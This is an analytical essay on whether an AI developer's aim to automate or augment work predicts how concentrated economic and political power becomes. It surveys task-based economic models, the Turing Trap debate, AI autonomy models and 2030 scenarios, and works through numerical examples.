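# Does an AI developer's intent to automate or augment work predict how concentrated power becomes?

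## The claim and the four links it depends on

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) have long had two ideas of what it is for. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether it could imitate a person so well that nobody could tell their answers apart. Ten years later J.C.R. Licklider, a computer scientist at MIT, hoped people and computers would think together in ways no human brain ever had. The MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, want developers to take up Licklider's idea and complain that the field prizes machines that exceed all human capabilities. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines the artificial general intelligence (AGI) it is trying to build as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

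Whether a developer aims to replace workers or assist them plainly matters to the workers. The larger claim is that this aim also predicts who will be able to make the important economic and political decisions decades from now.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI takes over the work people do in them, with no sudden takeover by machines. People worried about that loss can treat a developer's intent as an early warning, and perhaps try to change it, if it predicts where power ends up; otherwise they should watch something else.

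### The Turing Trap

The best-known version of the claim is in *The Turing Trap*, by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022). His argument starts with the difference between a complement and a substitute. A bulldozer is a complement to its driver. It is no use without the driver, and an employer will pay more for someone who can move earth with a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel. A machine that does the driver's job is a substitute. It gives the employer an alternative, so the driver has less bargaining power over pay and, Brynjolfsson adds, over political decisions.

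Brynjolfsson accepts that a rich, fully automated society could tax the owners of the machines and share out the proceeds. But he doubts that this would be safe, because the people receiving the money would have no bargaining power if the owners changed their minds. He cites free trade as a warning. Economists recommended opening markets and compensating the workers who lost out, but in his telling the winners gained power and then reneged on the compensation. With AI, he fears that the wealthy will buy political influence and use it to protect their wealth, and that people with neither will be caught in the trap, with no way to improve their position.

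This argument rests on the idea that much of what makes a worker hard to replace is in the worker's head, where nobody else can own it. Brynjolfsson draws on incomplete contracts theory, a branch of economics based on the fact that no contract can cover every eventuality. When something unforeseen comes up, whoever controls an asset the business cannot do without has bargaining power, and so gets a higher income and a say in decisions. Once a machine has learned what the worker knows, a company can own that knowledge, copy it and gather it in one place. Brynjolfsson says this makes a concentration of power possible, not inevitable.

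Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation is worth more in the long run. If the ancient Greeks had automated every job they had, they would have enjoyed a great deal of leisure and very cheap clay pots, but none of the goods people have invented since. He blames three groups for the choice to automate. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know those abilities are possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine for a worker than to reorganise a business. Politicians have written a US tax code under which, in 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains. Only the researchers' motive is a developer's intent in the ordinary sense. The managers' motive and the tax code would remain even if every AI company changed its stated aims.

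Brynjolfsson uses historical evidence to argue that augmentation has served workers well. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers over far more miles, and demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. He also notes that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. This is weaker evidence, because weaving, washing and many other tasks were automated over the same period, so the rise in pay doesn't separate the effects of augmentation from those of automation.

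Brynjolfsson writes that most technologies have elements of both augmentation and substitution, and that the outcome depends a great deal on how people deploy them. He does not claim that the developer's aim settles it. More recently, Brynjolfsson (2026), in *AI Changed Work Forever in 2025*, called the choice between broad empowerment and rigid centralisation a societal question and not a technological one. (The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have raised a different objection, that automating one person's task can augment somebody else.) So the Turing Trap is strictly a claim about what happens when employers use AI to replace people. Connecting that to the developer's intent takes extra steps, which are the source of much of the uncertainty.

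### What the terms mean

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform, such as stripping the insulation off a cable. An electrician's job consists of many such tasks. Automation means a machine takes over a task people used to do. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a robot that installs cabling in new buildings. Augmentation means a technology makes people more productive at tasks they keep, as an electric cable stripper does, or lets them do tasks they could not do before.

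That definition of augmentation includes technologies that affect workers in quite different ways. The electric wire stripper lets an electrician finish sooner, but if the price of an installation falls far enough, electricians can earn less. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider its effect on workers ambiguous. They reserve "unambiguously pro-worker" for technologies that create new tasks that require people. Their example is fibre-optic cable, which people had to learn to plan, install and maintain. A developer can therefore keep a sincere promise to augment workers without making them better off.

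Developer intent is the aim a developer states for its technology or reveals through its actions. A firm that advertises supermarket self-checkouts as a way to run a shop with fewer cashiers is stating an intent to automate. Another firm might call the same machine a "cashier's helper" but reveal the same intent by rewarding its engineers for every cashier the machine replaces.

The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. If a café adds £100,000 of value in a year and pays £60,000 of it to its staff, its labour share is 60%. For a whole sector, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) defines it as labour compensation divided by current-dollar output. On that series, the share was lower than a year earlier in every quarter from the third of 2025 to the third of 2026. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of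 2026, which the Bureau reported as its lowest level in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. But Kulveit and colleagues, using a different series, describe the share of US GDP paid to labour as stable at around 60% for over a century. Economists who do find a decline, including Acemoglu and colleagues, trace it back two decades, so AI cannot have caused all of it.

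Bargaining power is what a group can obtain because others need its cooperation. The only plumber in a village has a lot of it when a pipe bursts. Power concentration means that a shrinking number of people or organisations can decide economic or political outcomes without the consent of others. This happens in a housing cooperative if the members used to vote on every repair but the chair now signs the contracts alone.

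### Three things people call power

Writers on this subject often move between income inequality, market concentration and political control without distinguishing them. Brynjolfsson goes from wages to wealth to democracy within a few paragraphs of his essay. Inequality, concentration and control may rise together, but evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the others.

Income inequality is the difference in what people earn. Surgeons earn far more than hospital cleaners, but their higher pay does not give them control of the government. Market concentration is the share of an industry's sales that goes to a few firms. In US retailing, the four largest firms' share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% now, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. Political control concerns who makes binding decisions and whether anyone else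 can refuse those decisions or vote the decision-makers out.

Brynjolfsson and his co-author, the economist Zoë Hitzig, treat the step from economic to political power more carefully than the 2022 essay did. They say it needs its own explanation, and they offer several. Large firms can afford more lobbying. Firms whose AI systems search, summarise and select the news become gatekeepers of public debate. Over time, people who expect AI to make their skills worthless may invest less in education, which could weaken the civic habits that democracies rely on. They call this last explanation an open empirical question. They also conclude that whether centralisation is a political problem depends less on the centralisation itself than on how far the powerful have to answer to others.

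Their paper also complicates the Turing Trap, because in its account control can move to the centre while people keep their jobs. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The shops still had managers, but those managers no longer made the plans.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this with a headquarters and two local managers. When only the manager has the local knowledge, the business does better if the manager owns the local assets, because ownership gives the manager a reason to put in effort that no contract can specify. Suppose AI turns that knowledge into data that headquarters can hold. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α be the fraction of that value, before the multiplication, that the manager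 could get without headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to produce more in total whenever λ > 1 + 3α. For example, if a manager could get a fifth of the value alone, α is 0.2, and central ownership produces more whenever coordination multiplies the value by more than 1.6.

This result concerns efficiency in a small model, and the paper's retail figures mostly describe a period before modern AI. Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the paper, accepts that it identifies a real possibility. If the paper is right about the mechanism, an assistant that learns from the experts who use it may make every one of them more productive, as its developer intended, while also transferring their knowledge to head office. The technology would then concentrate power regardless of how many workers anyone needs.

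### The four links

The claim that intent predicts power needs each of these to hold:

1. Intent to product. Developers who want to replace labour build things that replace it, and developers who want to assist workers build things that assist them.
2. Product to use. Customers use the product in the way its developer had in mind.
3. Use to demand for labour. Automating uses make employers need people less, and augmenting uses keep them needing people or make them need people more.
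4. Demand for labour to power. When employers and governments need people less, those people lose their say, and control passes to fewer hands.

Acemoglu and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how the earlier links can hold or fail. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. In the example, an airline is choosing between AI tools for its mechanics. One tool, an "Automator", watches through a camera on a hard hat and tells an untrained person which screw to turn. Its makers hope to bring in robots eventually, but for now it needs people to do the physical work, and the airline might even hire more of them. Pay would still fall, because the airline would no longer be buying scarce expertise. The number of jobs could therefore hold steady or rise while workers lost bargaining power.

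The airline could instead buy an "Assistant" that suggests tests to a trained mechanic, fills in the paperwork and helps with rare faults. Here the product matches the developer's intent. But the tool also lets beginners do work that used to require a veteran, and Acemoglu and colleagues admit that veterans may suffer from the competition. How much they suffer depends on how the airline uses the tool. Only their last example, a tool that trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, avoids this problem, since hardly anyone does that work yet.

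The example covers only wages, so it doesn't show whether mechanics who earn less also have less political influence. They might not, because people in a democracy can vote even if they have no job. Having a job also doesn't guarantee influence, since most workers in a dictatorship either can't vote or can't change anything by voting.

### What "predicts" could mean

In its weakest sense, "predicts" means correlation. Technology from developers who say they want to replace labour would be accompanied by concentrated power more often than technology from other developers. That would help a forecaster who knew nothing else about the developers, but it would not show that their intent had any effect.

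There is good reason to suspect that a developer's stated intent to automate work isn't what leads it to build automation. At a panel discussion reported by MIT Sloan, Acemoglu said that technology companies' business models "are not really aligned with that pro-worker dimension", and he called the pursuit of AGI "the enemy of pro-worker AI". He may well be right about both, and a company that makes its money from automation has a motive both to build it and to announce it as its mission. The profit motive could therefore explain both the product and the mission statement.

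In a more demanding sense, intent predicts concentration of power only if the correlation survives once the forecaster knows the developer's incentives and what its systems can do. Suppose, for illustration, that incentives correlate at 0.7 with both stated intent and later concentration of power, and that nothing else connects intent with power. Intent and power will then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, but the correlation will be zero among developers who face the same incentives. Differences in capability can also produce a misleading correlation, because a company whose system cannot yet do a job unaided has good reason to describe it as an assistant, and may describe it differently once the system can.

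In its strongest, causal sense, the claim is that changing a developer's intent would change how concentrated power becomes, with the market and the technology held fixed. Founders, employees and campaigners need to know whether this is true because they might try to change that intent. A correlation that remains after the comparison above is some evidence of a causal effect, but not proof, since an unmeasured factor could still be causing both the intent and the concentration.

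For a developer's intent to predict how concentrated power becomes, even as a simple correlation, all four links need to be strong. Suppose each link is a correlation of 0.7, which is high by the standards of social science, and each step depends only on the one before it. If the relationships are linear, the correlations multiply to 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so intent would account for roughly 6% of the variation in how concentrated power becomes. If each link is 0.5, the overall correlation is about 0.06, and intent accounts for less than half of one per cent. A single weak link can make the overall correlation small even when the others are strong. Three links at 0.9 and one at 0.2 give about 0.15.

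These numbers are also invented, and the assumption behind them could be wrong. For example, a company that wants to replace labour might also lobby governments directly, which would connect its intent to power without involving its products. The arithmetic only shows why four links that each sound reasonable can make a weak chain, and why each link needs its own test.

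## What task-based models say about automation and augmentation

The third link is the effect of how people use a technology on how much employers need them. Economists usually study it with task-based models, in which production is a list of tasks and pay depends on which tasks employers give to people and which to machines. Most of the current argument about AI is based on the version in *The Race between Man and Machine*, by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018).

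### How the task model works

Suppose we line up 100 tasks. The tasks that machines do best relative to people, such as adding up columns of figures, are on the left, and the tasks where people have the greatest advantage are on the right.

An employer gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a worker costs £20 an hour and completes four units of a task, while a machine costs £30 an hour to rent and completes ten. The worker costs £5 per unit and the machine £3, so the machine gets the task. In general, the machine gets the task when its productivity relative to a worker's (here 10/4, or 2.5) is greater than its hourly cost relative to a worker's (here 30/20, or 1.5). Tasks are ordered so that machines' relative productivity falls from left to right, so machines do every task to the left of a single threshold and people do the rest.

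Automation moves the threshold to the right, so people lose tasks and employers need less labour for the same output (the displacement effect). But production also gets cheaper, which makes the economy richer and raises demand for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect).

In the model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), new tasks in which people have the advantage replace old tasks done by machines. This "reinstatement effect" always raises both the labour share and the demand for labour in the model. When Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to US industries, they attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

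### A worked example

The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. Suppose buyers spend the same amount on each of 100 tasks and people do 60 of them, so the labour share is 60%. If machines take over ten more tasks, the share drops to 50%. That is five-sixths of the old share, so wages rise only if output per worker grows by more than 20%. If the same technology also brings five new tasks for people, the share is 55%, and output per worker has to grow by only about 9% before wages rise.

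Whether output grows by that much depends heavily on how easily the economy can add machines. Suppose machines can do the ten tasks for half of what workers cost at the old prices. If the stock of machines can't grow, output rises by only 5% and wages fall by 12.5%, because scarce machines must cover more tasks and their owners can charge more for them. To keep wages from falling in this case, machines would have to cost about an eighth as much as workers at the old prices. If firms can instead rent as many machines as they like at the old price, output per worker rises by 38% and wages rise by 15%. The labour share is 50% whether or not the stock of machines can grow.

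If a technology makes people 10% more productive at all 60 of their tasks and the stock of machines stays the same, output rises by a factor of 1.1 to the power 0.6, or about 6%. The labour share stays at 60%, so wages also rise by about 6%. Augmentation therefore looks much safer for workers than automation.

### When augmentation lowers the labour share

That comparison depends heavily on the assumption that buyers always spend the same amount on each task, which amounts to an elasticity of substitution of one. This elasticity measures how readily production shifts from one input to another when their relative prices change. When it is below one, the inputs are poor substitutes and whatever is in short supply becomes a bottleneck. If a bakery's staff learn to knead faster but the bakery has no more ovens, the ovens limit how much bread it can sell, and the owner of the ovens can ask for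 more rent.

In the standard formula, the ratio of labour's share of income to capital's share is proportional to (AL/K) to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where A is workers' productivity, L is the number of workers, K is the stock of capital and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. If σ is 0.5, that power is −1, so a 10% rise in A divides the ratio by 1.1. If the ratio starts at 60/40, or 1.5, it falls to 1.36, and labour's share falls from 60% to 57.7%. Output rises by 5.8%, wages by 1.7% and the income of capital's owners by 12%. If σ were below 0.4, wages would fall even though no tasks had been automated.

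This result depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.5 but reports that estimates range from below one to above one. If the elasticity is above one, the same 10% gain would raise the labour share. The fall in the labour share is also smaller if the stock of capital can grow. With the response of capital that Korinek and colleagues assume, the share would fall only to about 59.5%. So augmentation can shift income towards the owners of capital, but in these examples it shifts much less than automating ten tasks does.

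### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues build on the task model to sort technologies into five categories.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
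| Automating | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Pulse oximeter | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New-task-creating | Fibre-optic networks | Up | Up | Yes |

A pulse oximeter measures the oxygen level in a patient's blood through the skin. It lets a medical technician do in moments what once required someone to draw the blood, a laboratory to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician becomes more valuable, while the other workers' skills become somewhat less scarce unless they can move on to harder work.

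The row for capital-augmenting technology applies only when machines get better at tasks they already do. Acemoglu and colleagues note that making machines more productive at every task would also change which tasks go to workers, much as automation does. A developer who meant only to make an AI assistant better at everything might therefore move the threshold between human and machine tasks without planning to replace anyone.

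Task-based models also include a distinction between automating the skill a worker is paid for and automating other parts of the job. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed the word processor, which only saved them time at the keyboard, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which could automate the skill studios pay them for, making up stories.

New work is not always expert work, so even the one category with a clear "yes" needs care. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues regard these jobs as closer to more of the same work than to new work, because the pay was low and almost anyone could learn them quickly. But new tasks that do need scarce expertise have had a large effect over decades. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties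 that did not exist in 1940. They also think new tasks are the main reason that automation hasn't driven the labour share towards zero. Rich countries have automated more than poor ones, yet in 2020 the labour share was 60.5% in Northern America and 43.4% in Northern Africa.

Only one of the five categories gives a developer who wants to help workers a clear goal. That goal is hard to pursue because few people can predict which jobs a technology will create before the technology exists.

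### Automation that helps other workers

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) accept the task framework but dispute the conclusion that developers should avoid automation. They argue that the effect on inequality depends on whose tasks the machine takes over. If it takes over a rare and expensive skill, many more people may be able to do work that used to be closed to them.

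In the model, making a product takes equal amounts of two tasks. In medicine, task 1 might be diagnosis and task 2 the rest of a patient's care. Anyone can do task 2, but only skilled workers do task 1 well. Suppose there are three workers, one of them skilled. Each has two hours to work and could earn 0.3 an hour elsewhere.

Before AI, the skilled worker spends an hour on each task, makes one unit of the product and earns between 0.6 and 1, depending on how well he or she bargains. If giving each task to a different person would waste 30% of the output on coordination, the firm does better to hire only the skilled worker.

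Now an AI system can do task 1 for 0.2 per unit, so any worker can spend both hours on task 2. This yields two units, or 1.4 after the 30% lost to coordination. The AI costs 0.28, which leaves 1.12. Because firms compete for workers, each of the three earns 1.12, and total pay in the industry rises from at most 1 to 3.36. The two newcomers were already earning 0.6 each elsewhere, so the three workers' combined pay rises by less, from at most 2.2 to 3.36. The developer intended to copy a human skill, and the result nearly doubled the pay of two workers who never had it.

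The Turing Trap arises with different numbers. Suppose everyone is already skilled and the AI costs 0.4 per unit. A worker then makes 0.84 with the AI, after paying for it, compared with 1 without it, so wages fall if firms adopt it. Agrawal and colleagues add that AI can lower pay even if firms never adopt it, because the option to automate strengthens an employer's position in bargaining with skilled workers.

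The gains also depend on what the AI's owner charges. In the first example, raising the price from 0.2 to about 0.57 would leave the newcomers with 0.6, which is what they could have earned elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues say it is an open question whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to do this. This may be the most important question in the model for anyone worried about concentrated power, and knowing whether the AI automates or augments work isn't enough to answer it.

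Both sides discuss taxi driving. London's drivers spend three or four years memorising the city's streets for a test called the Knowledge. Digital maps automated that skill and, with dispatch apps, let almost anyone with a car compete. Agrawal and colleagues count this as a Turing Transformation, since Uber alone has more than ten times as many drivers in the United States as there were professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge the new opportunities but do not call the technology pro-worker. They calculate that the average earnings of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55% in 2018.

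The two groups hardly disagree about what happened. Agrawal and colleagues give more weight to the people who became drivers, and Acemoglu and colleagues to the value of the expertise. On the narrower question of bargaining power, the fall in pay is probably the better guide, because an industry can employ many more drivers while each becomes easier to replace.

Agrawal and colleagues also argue the reverse, using computers and the internet as their example. These technologies mostly did things that people could not do, so they count as augmenting on the usual definition. Yet they raised the productivity of people who were already well educated and displaced bookkeepers, clerks and factory workers. Agrawal and colleagues concede that many economists call computerisation automation, and take this as evidence that the labels are unreliable.

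### Can a tool be pro-worker?

Writing alone in 2026, Gans objected to the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, which defines a pro-worker technology as one that makes expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Gans points out that expertise gets much of its value from being scarce, and that giving more people a capability makes it less scarce. Teaching everyone to read and write made literacy less valuable to the few who already had it, but he doesn't recall anyone calling universal education bad for workers.

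Gans's comparison with mass literacy is a good one, but it weakens Acemoglu and colleagues' argument less than he suggests. They call expertise-levelling technology ambiguous, not harmful, and mass literacy surely did put some scribes out of work. The comparison does show that "pro-worker" can mean that a technology benefits most workers or that it supports the price of expertise, and a technology can easily do one without the other.

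Gans also wants economists to begin with a market failure, as they did with fossil fuels, where the price left out the cost of pollution. Acemoglu and colleagues offer reasons why firms and developers favour automation, but Gans finds it hard to connect those reasons with the policies they propose.

Tadepalli (2026), in *There’s no such thing as pro-worker AI*, goes further. He argues that the effect on labour is a property of the economy and not of the tool. Fertiliser automates none of a farmworker's tasks. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so a farm sector with higher yields needs fewer workers. (He makes a similar point about bank tellers, whose jobs survived the cash machine and then declined with mobile banking.)

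The same tool, built with the same intent, can raise or lower employment in an industry, depending on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose 100 people make a product, their labour is the only cost, and a new tool makes each of them 10% more productive. The price falls by about 9%. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy about 5% more, and the industry needs about 95 workers. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy 21% more, and the industry needs 110 workers.

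This calculation also gives the same result whether the tool helped people work faster or took over a few of their tasks, provided that output per worker rises by the same 10% and the tool costs almost nothing. Counting jobs in one industry therefore can't distinguish augmentation from automation.

Acemoglu and colleagues' examples of pro-worker AI include "More Like This", a US Patent and Trademark Office tool. It helps examiners find earlier inventions similar to the one in an application. They accept that whether it is pro-worker depends on whether the office uses the time saved to hire fewer examiners. Tadepalli concludes that nobody awarding a research grant could certify such a tool as pro-worker in advance. He thinks policies to change market incentives, such as taxing labour and software equally, make more sense, but are really ways of redistributing income.

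Acemoglu and colleagues can partly answer this. They already concede the point about prices, which is why they call labour-augmenting technology ambiguous. Tadepalli says that they understand this and that he objects to their rhetoric. They can also reply that the elasticity of demand determines how many people an industry employs but not how its income is split, which depends on the division of tasks. In their framework, automation lowers the labour share of the industry that adopts it, whether customers want 5% more of the product or 21% more. They also report that automation's indirect effects on other sectors have contributed relatively little to demand for labour in the United States since the Second World War.

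That reply works better for the labour share than for jobs or wages. It also leaves the word "unambiguously" open to challenge, because a technology that creates new tasks for people in one industry can still make another industry's product obsolete, and a model of the first industry alone leaves out that loss. Knowing the kind of technology helps a forecaster predict who gets the income, but predicting who has work also requires knowing a lot about demand.

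### Co-pilots and co-workers

The models discussed so far treat automation and augmentation as changes to tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) instead distinguishes AI systems by whether they can work alone, which is closer to a choice that a developer makes. In its model, a non-autonomous system is a co-pilot that can only give advice, while an autonomous one can also be a co-worker and do a job by itself.

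In the model, people differ in how many problems they can solve. The less knowledgeable become workers, who handle routine cases and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, called solvers, who work only on those. AI is then introduced with a fixed level of knowledge, and computing power is so plentiful that human time is the constraint.

With autonomous AI, the most knowledgeable people always gain, as long as their knowledge exceeds the AI's, because they can supervise cheap AI workers. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough. A person with exactly the AI's level of knowledge always loses. With non-autonomous AI, the least knowledgeable do best, since they get expert help without AI competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable do worse than they would with autonomous AI, because they compete with the AI to give advice and have no AI workers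 to supervise.

In one of the cases they plot, for example, the AI can solve 85% of problems, and answering a question takes a helper half an hour, so one helper can support two people who can't solve anything themselves. If the AI is autonomous, an hour of its time costs 0.85, because that is what it could produce on its own. Two people who share that hour each produce 0.85 an hour with the AI's help, pay 0.425 for it and keep 0.425. If the AI can only advise, there is more computing power than anyone can use, so its price falls to zero and each person keeps the full 0.85.

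Total output is strictly lower with non-autonomous AI, however, because some computing power sits idle. A government that banned autonomous AI would give up output to help the least knowledgeable people, and a company that declined to build it would give up profit.

This model is the best theoretical support for the idea that a developer's design choices affect who gains. The same AI, with the same knowledge, doubles the pay of the people at the bottom if it can't work alone, and its autonomy determines whether the owners of computing power earn anything. But every firm in the model can use the AI and nobody has a monopoly on it, so the model can't capture the power over price that Agrawal and colleagues worry about. When the AI isn't autonomous, the model also assumes that the reasons are technical or regulatory, so it can't show whether a developer's preference for co-pilots would survive.

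### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues apply a task model to the whole US economy. Their paper, written for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, describes three scenarios without assigning probabilities to them. In their model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ about 62% of workers. People who lose cognitive jobs have to look for other work, often in occupations they don't know.

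| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Portion of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Portion of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results in 2030* | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
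| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the modest scenario, one new task is created for every two that are automated, which is similar to what happened from 1987 to 2017. In the four decades before 1987, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation.

In this model, AI raises productivity by the amount of work it affects multiplied by the saving on each task. To a first approximation, that gain is the same whether AI helps workers or replaces them, but the choice greatly affects who receives the money. When a task is automated, the whole wage for it moves to capital, even if automating it saves very little.

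The three scenarios don't isolate the effect of automating work rather than assisting workers, since AI also spreads further and saves more in the extreme case, but the model's equations can. In this calculation, AI reaches as much work as in the extreme scenario and saves as much on each piece, but always assists a worker. Ignoring the time people take to change jobs, the labour share in 2030 would be about 59%, compared with 45% in the published scenario. The average wage would be about 19% above its path without AI, compared with 10%. GDP would be only about 21% above its path without AI, compared with 32%, because firms would add less capital.

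This large difference suggests that the mix of automation and augmentation matters a great deal once AI is powerful and widely used. But Korinek and colleagues assume that the technology determines whether a piece of work is automated or augmented, and that firms take this as given. Anyone who attributes the difference to the developer's intent therefore has to show separately that developers control the mix.

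The wage results also depend heavily on how quickly investors supply more capital when its return rises, as Tadepalli's argument would suggest. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about this response. When capital responded weakly, the average wage was 9.2% lower than it would have been without AI. When investors supplied as much as firms wanted at the old return, it was 30.1% higher. The labour share varied much less, ranging from 41.2% to 49.1%, and was far below 60% in every version. In this model, automation predicts how income divides between labour and capital fairly reliably, but it is a poor predictor of whether the average worker is richer.

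Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, lists criticisms from economists who reviewed a draft. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects that are already visible. The model also stops at 2030 and leaves out robots that could do physical work. Leaving them out makes the outlook too favorable for workers outside the cognitive occupations, whose wages rise by 33.6% in the extreme scenario because these workers become relatively scarce.

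Total labour income in that scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore what cognitive workers had lost. They add that compensation on this scale has no precedent, and that compensation mostly hasn't happened on its own after past displacements. Their model leaves out politics. It also treats capital as a single stock, so its results would be the same whether the extra capital income went to millions of pension savers or to a handful of founders.

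## Whether a developer's intent can survive competition

Unlike the firms in Korinek and colleagues' model, developers can choose between building AI that automates work and AI that assists workers. But they compete with rivals for customers and investors, so if automation is more profitable, a company that sets out to assist workers may have to change its plans or shrink. Its original intent would then be a poor predictor of the products people end up using.

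### How markets steer invention

Directed technical change is the theory that prices, market size and policy influence which kinds of technology people invent. Economists have worked on it since the 1960s, and they assume that inventors follow profit. A machine that saves 1,000 hours of work a year is worth up to £10,000 a year to an employer who pays £10 an hour, and up to £30,000 to one who pays £30. High wages therefore encourage people to invent labour-saving machines.

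Market size matters because an invention costs about as much to develop for a thousand users as for a million, which favours tools for common kinds of worker. But when a kind of worker becomes more common, whatever those workers make gets cheaper, so helping them make more of it is worth less. In the standard model, the elasticity of substitution between two kinds of worker determines which effect is larger. If the number of workers without degrees doubles relative to the number with degrees, the relative profit from inventions that make workers without degrees more productive rises by 41% when the elasticity is 2 and halves when it is 0.5.

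Taxes change these calculations. In the model in *Redistributive Income Taxation with Directed Technical Change* (2020), a more progressive income tax leads less skilled people to work more relative to the highly skilled. Under certain conditions, firms respond by developing technology that suits the less skilled, which narrows the pay gap even before tax. Current policy mostly encourages the opposite. Brynjolfsson blames the tax code for taxing work more heavily than capital, and the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz point out in *Steering Technological Progress* (2021) that central banks had also kept capital cheap for over a decade. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) adds that the US corporate tax code treats spending on machinery more favourably than spending on training.

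Inventors also build on what they already know. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) compares how an industry's stock of patented knowledge and the demand for its products affect the direction of technological change. Growth in knowledge tended to make that change labour-saving, while demand tended to do the opposite. The study predates today's AI systems, but it suggests that technologists guided by their own discoveries rather than by demand may move towards saving labour even if none of them intends to.

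Early choices can last because products get cheaper as people make more of them. Suppose a product's cost falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles. Two equally good designs start out at the same cost, but one wins some early orders, and its makers end up producing eight times as many units as the other's. That is three doublings, so it now costs 0.8³, or about 51%, of what the other costs. This is path dependence, and it gives intent a role in the theory. Without it, any profit-seeking inventor who faces the same prices should make the same choice. With it, a founder's preference between two nearly equal designs could decide which one gets the early orders, and buyers might still be choosing that design long after the founder has left.

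### Why the market might automate too much

Tools that are useful to workers should be profitable, so Acemoglu and colleagues have to explain why companies don't build more of them. Part of their explanation is that the employers who buy AI may prefer machines that replace workers. Managers in a dispute with a union may want to depend less on its members. Even without a union, employers may want to automate jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere, a difference economists call a rent. Suppose a firm sells £100 of goods and pays its staff £60, although they could earn only £45 in another job. A machine would make only £95 of goods and cost £50 to run. Profit would rise from £40 to £45, so the shareholders would want the machine, but the staff would lose £15, leaving the economy as a whole £10 worse off.

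Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, firms do the same when workers have market power, pursuing inventions that make those workers easier to replace even if production becomes less efficient. This at least partly answers Gans's complaint, repeated in AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), that nobody has identified the market failure. It also means that a developer who refuses to build such an invention turns away customers who would pay for it even though it does the job worse.

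The rest of Acemoglu and colleagues' explanation concerns developers. The leading AI firms have built their expertise and sales around automation software for businesses, and tools for workers might take sales from their main products. Start-ups that build on those firms' platforms, or hope to sell to them, have similar incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the field's devotion to machines that outthink people, a "pro-automation, pro-AGI mindset" that affects where firms, researchers and funders put their money.

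Acemoglu gave a slightly different list in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished in translation. He blames four things: the big technology companies' existing business of selling software and advertising, markets so concentrated that newcomers struggle, an ideological attachment to superhuman machines, and technology leaders' low opinion of human skills. If the people who run AI companies changed their minds, that could remove the last two causes, but the business models and the concentrated markets would remain.

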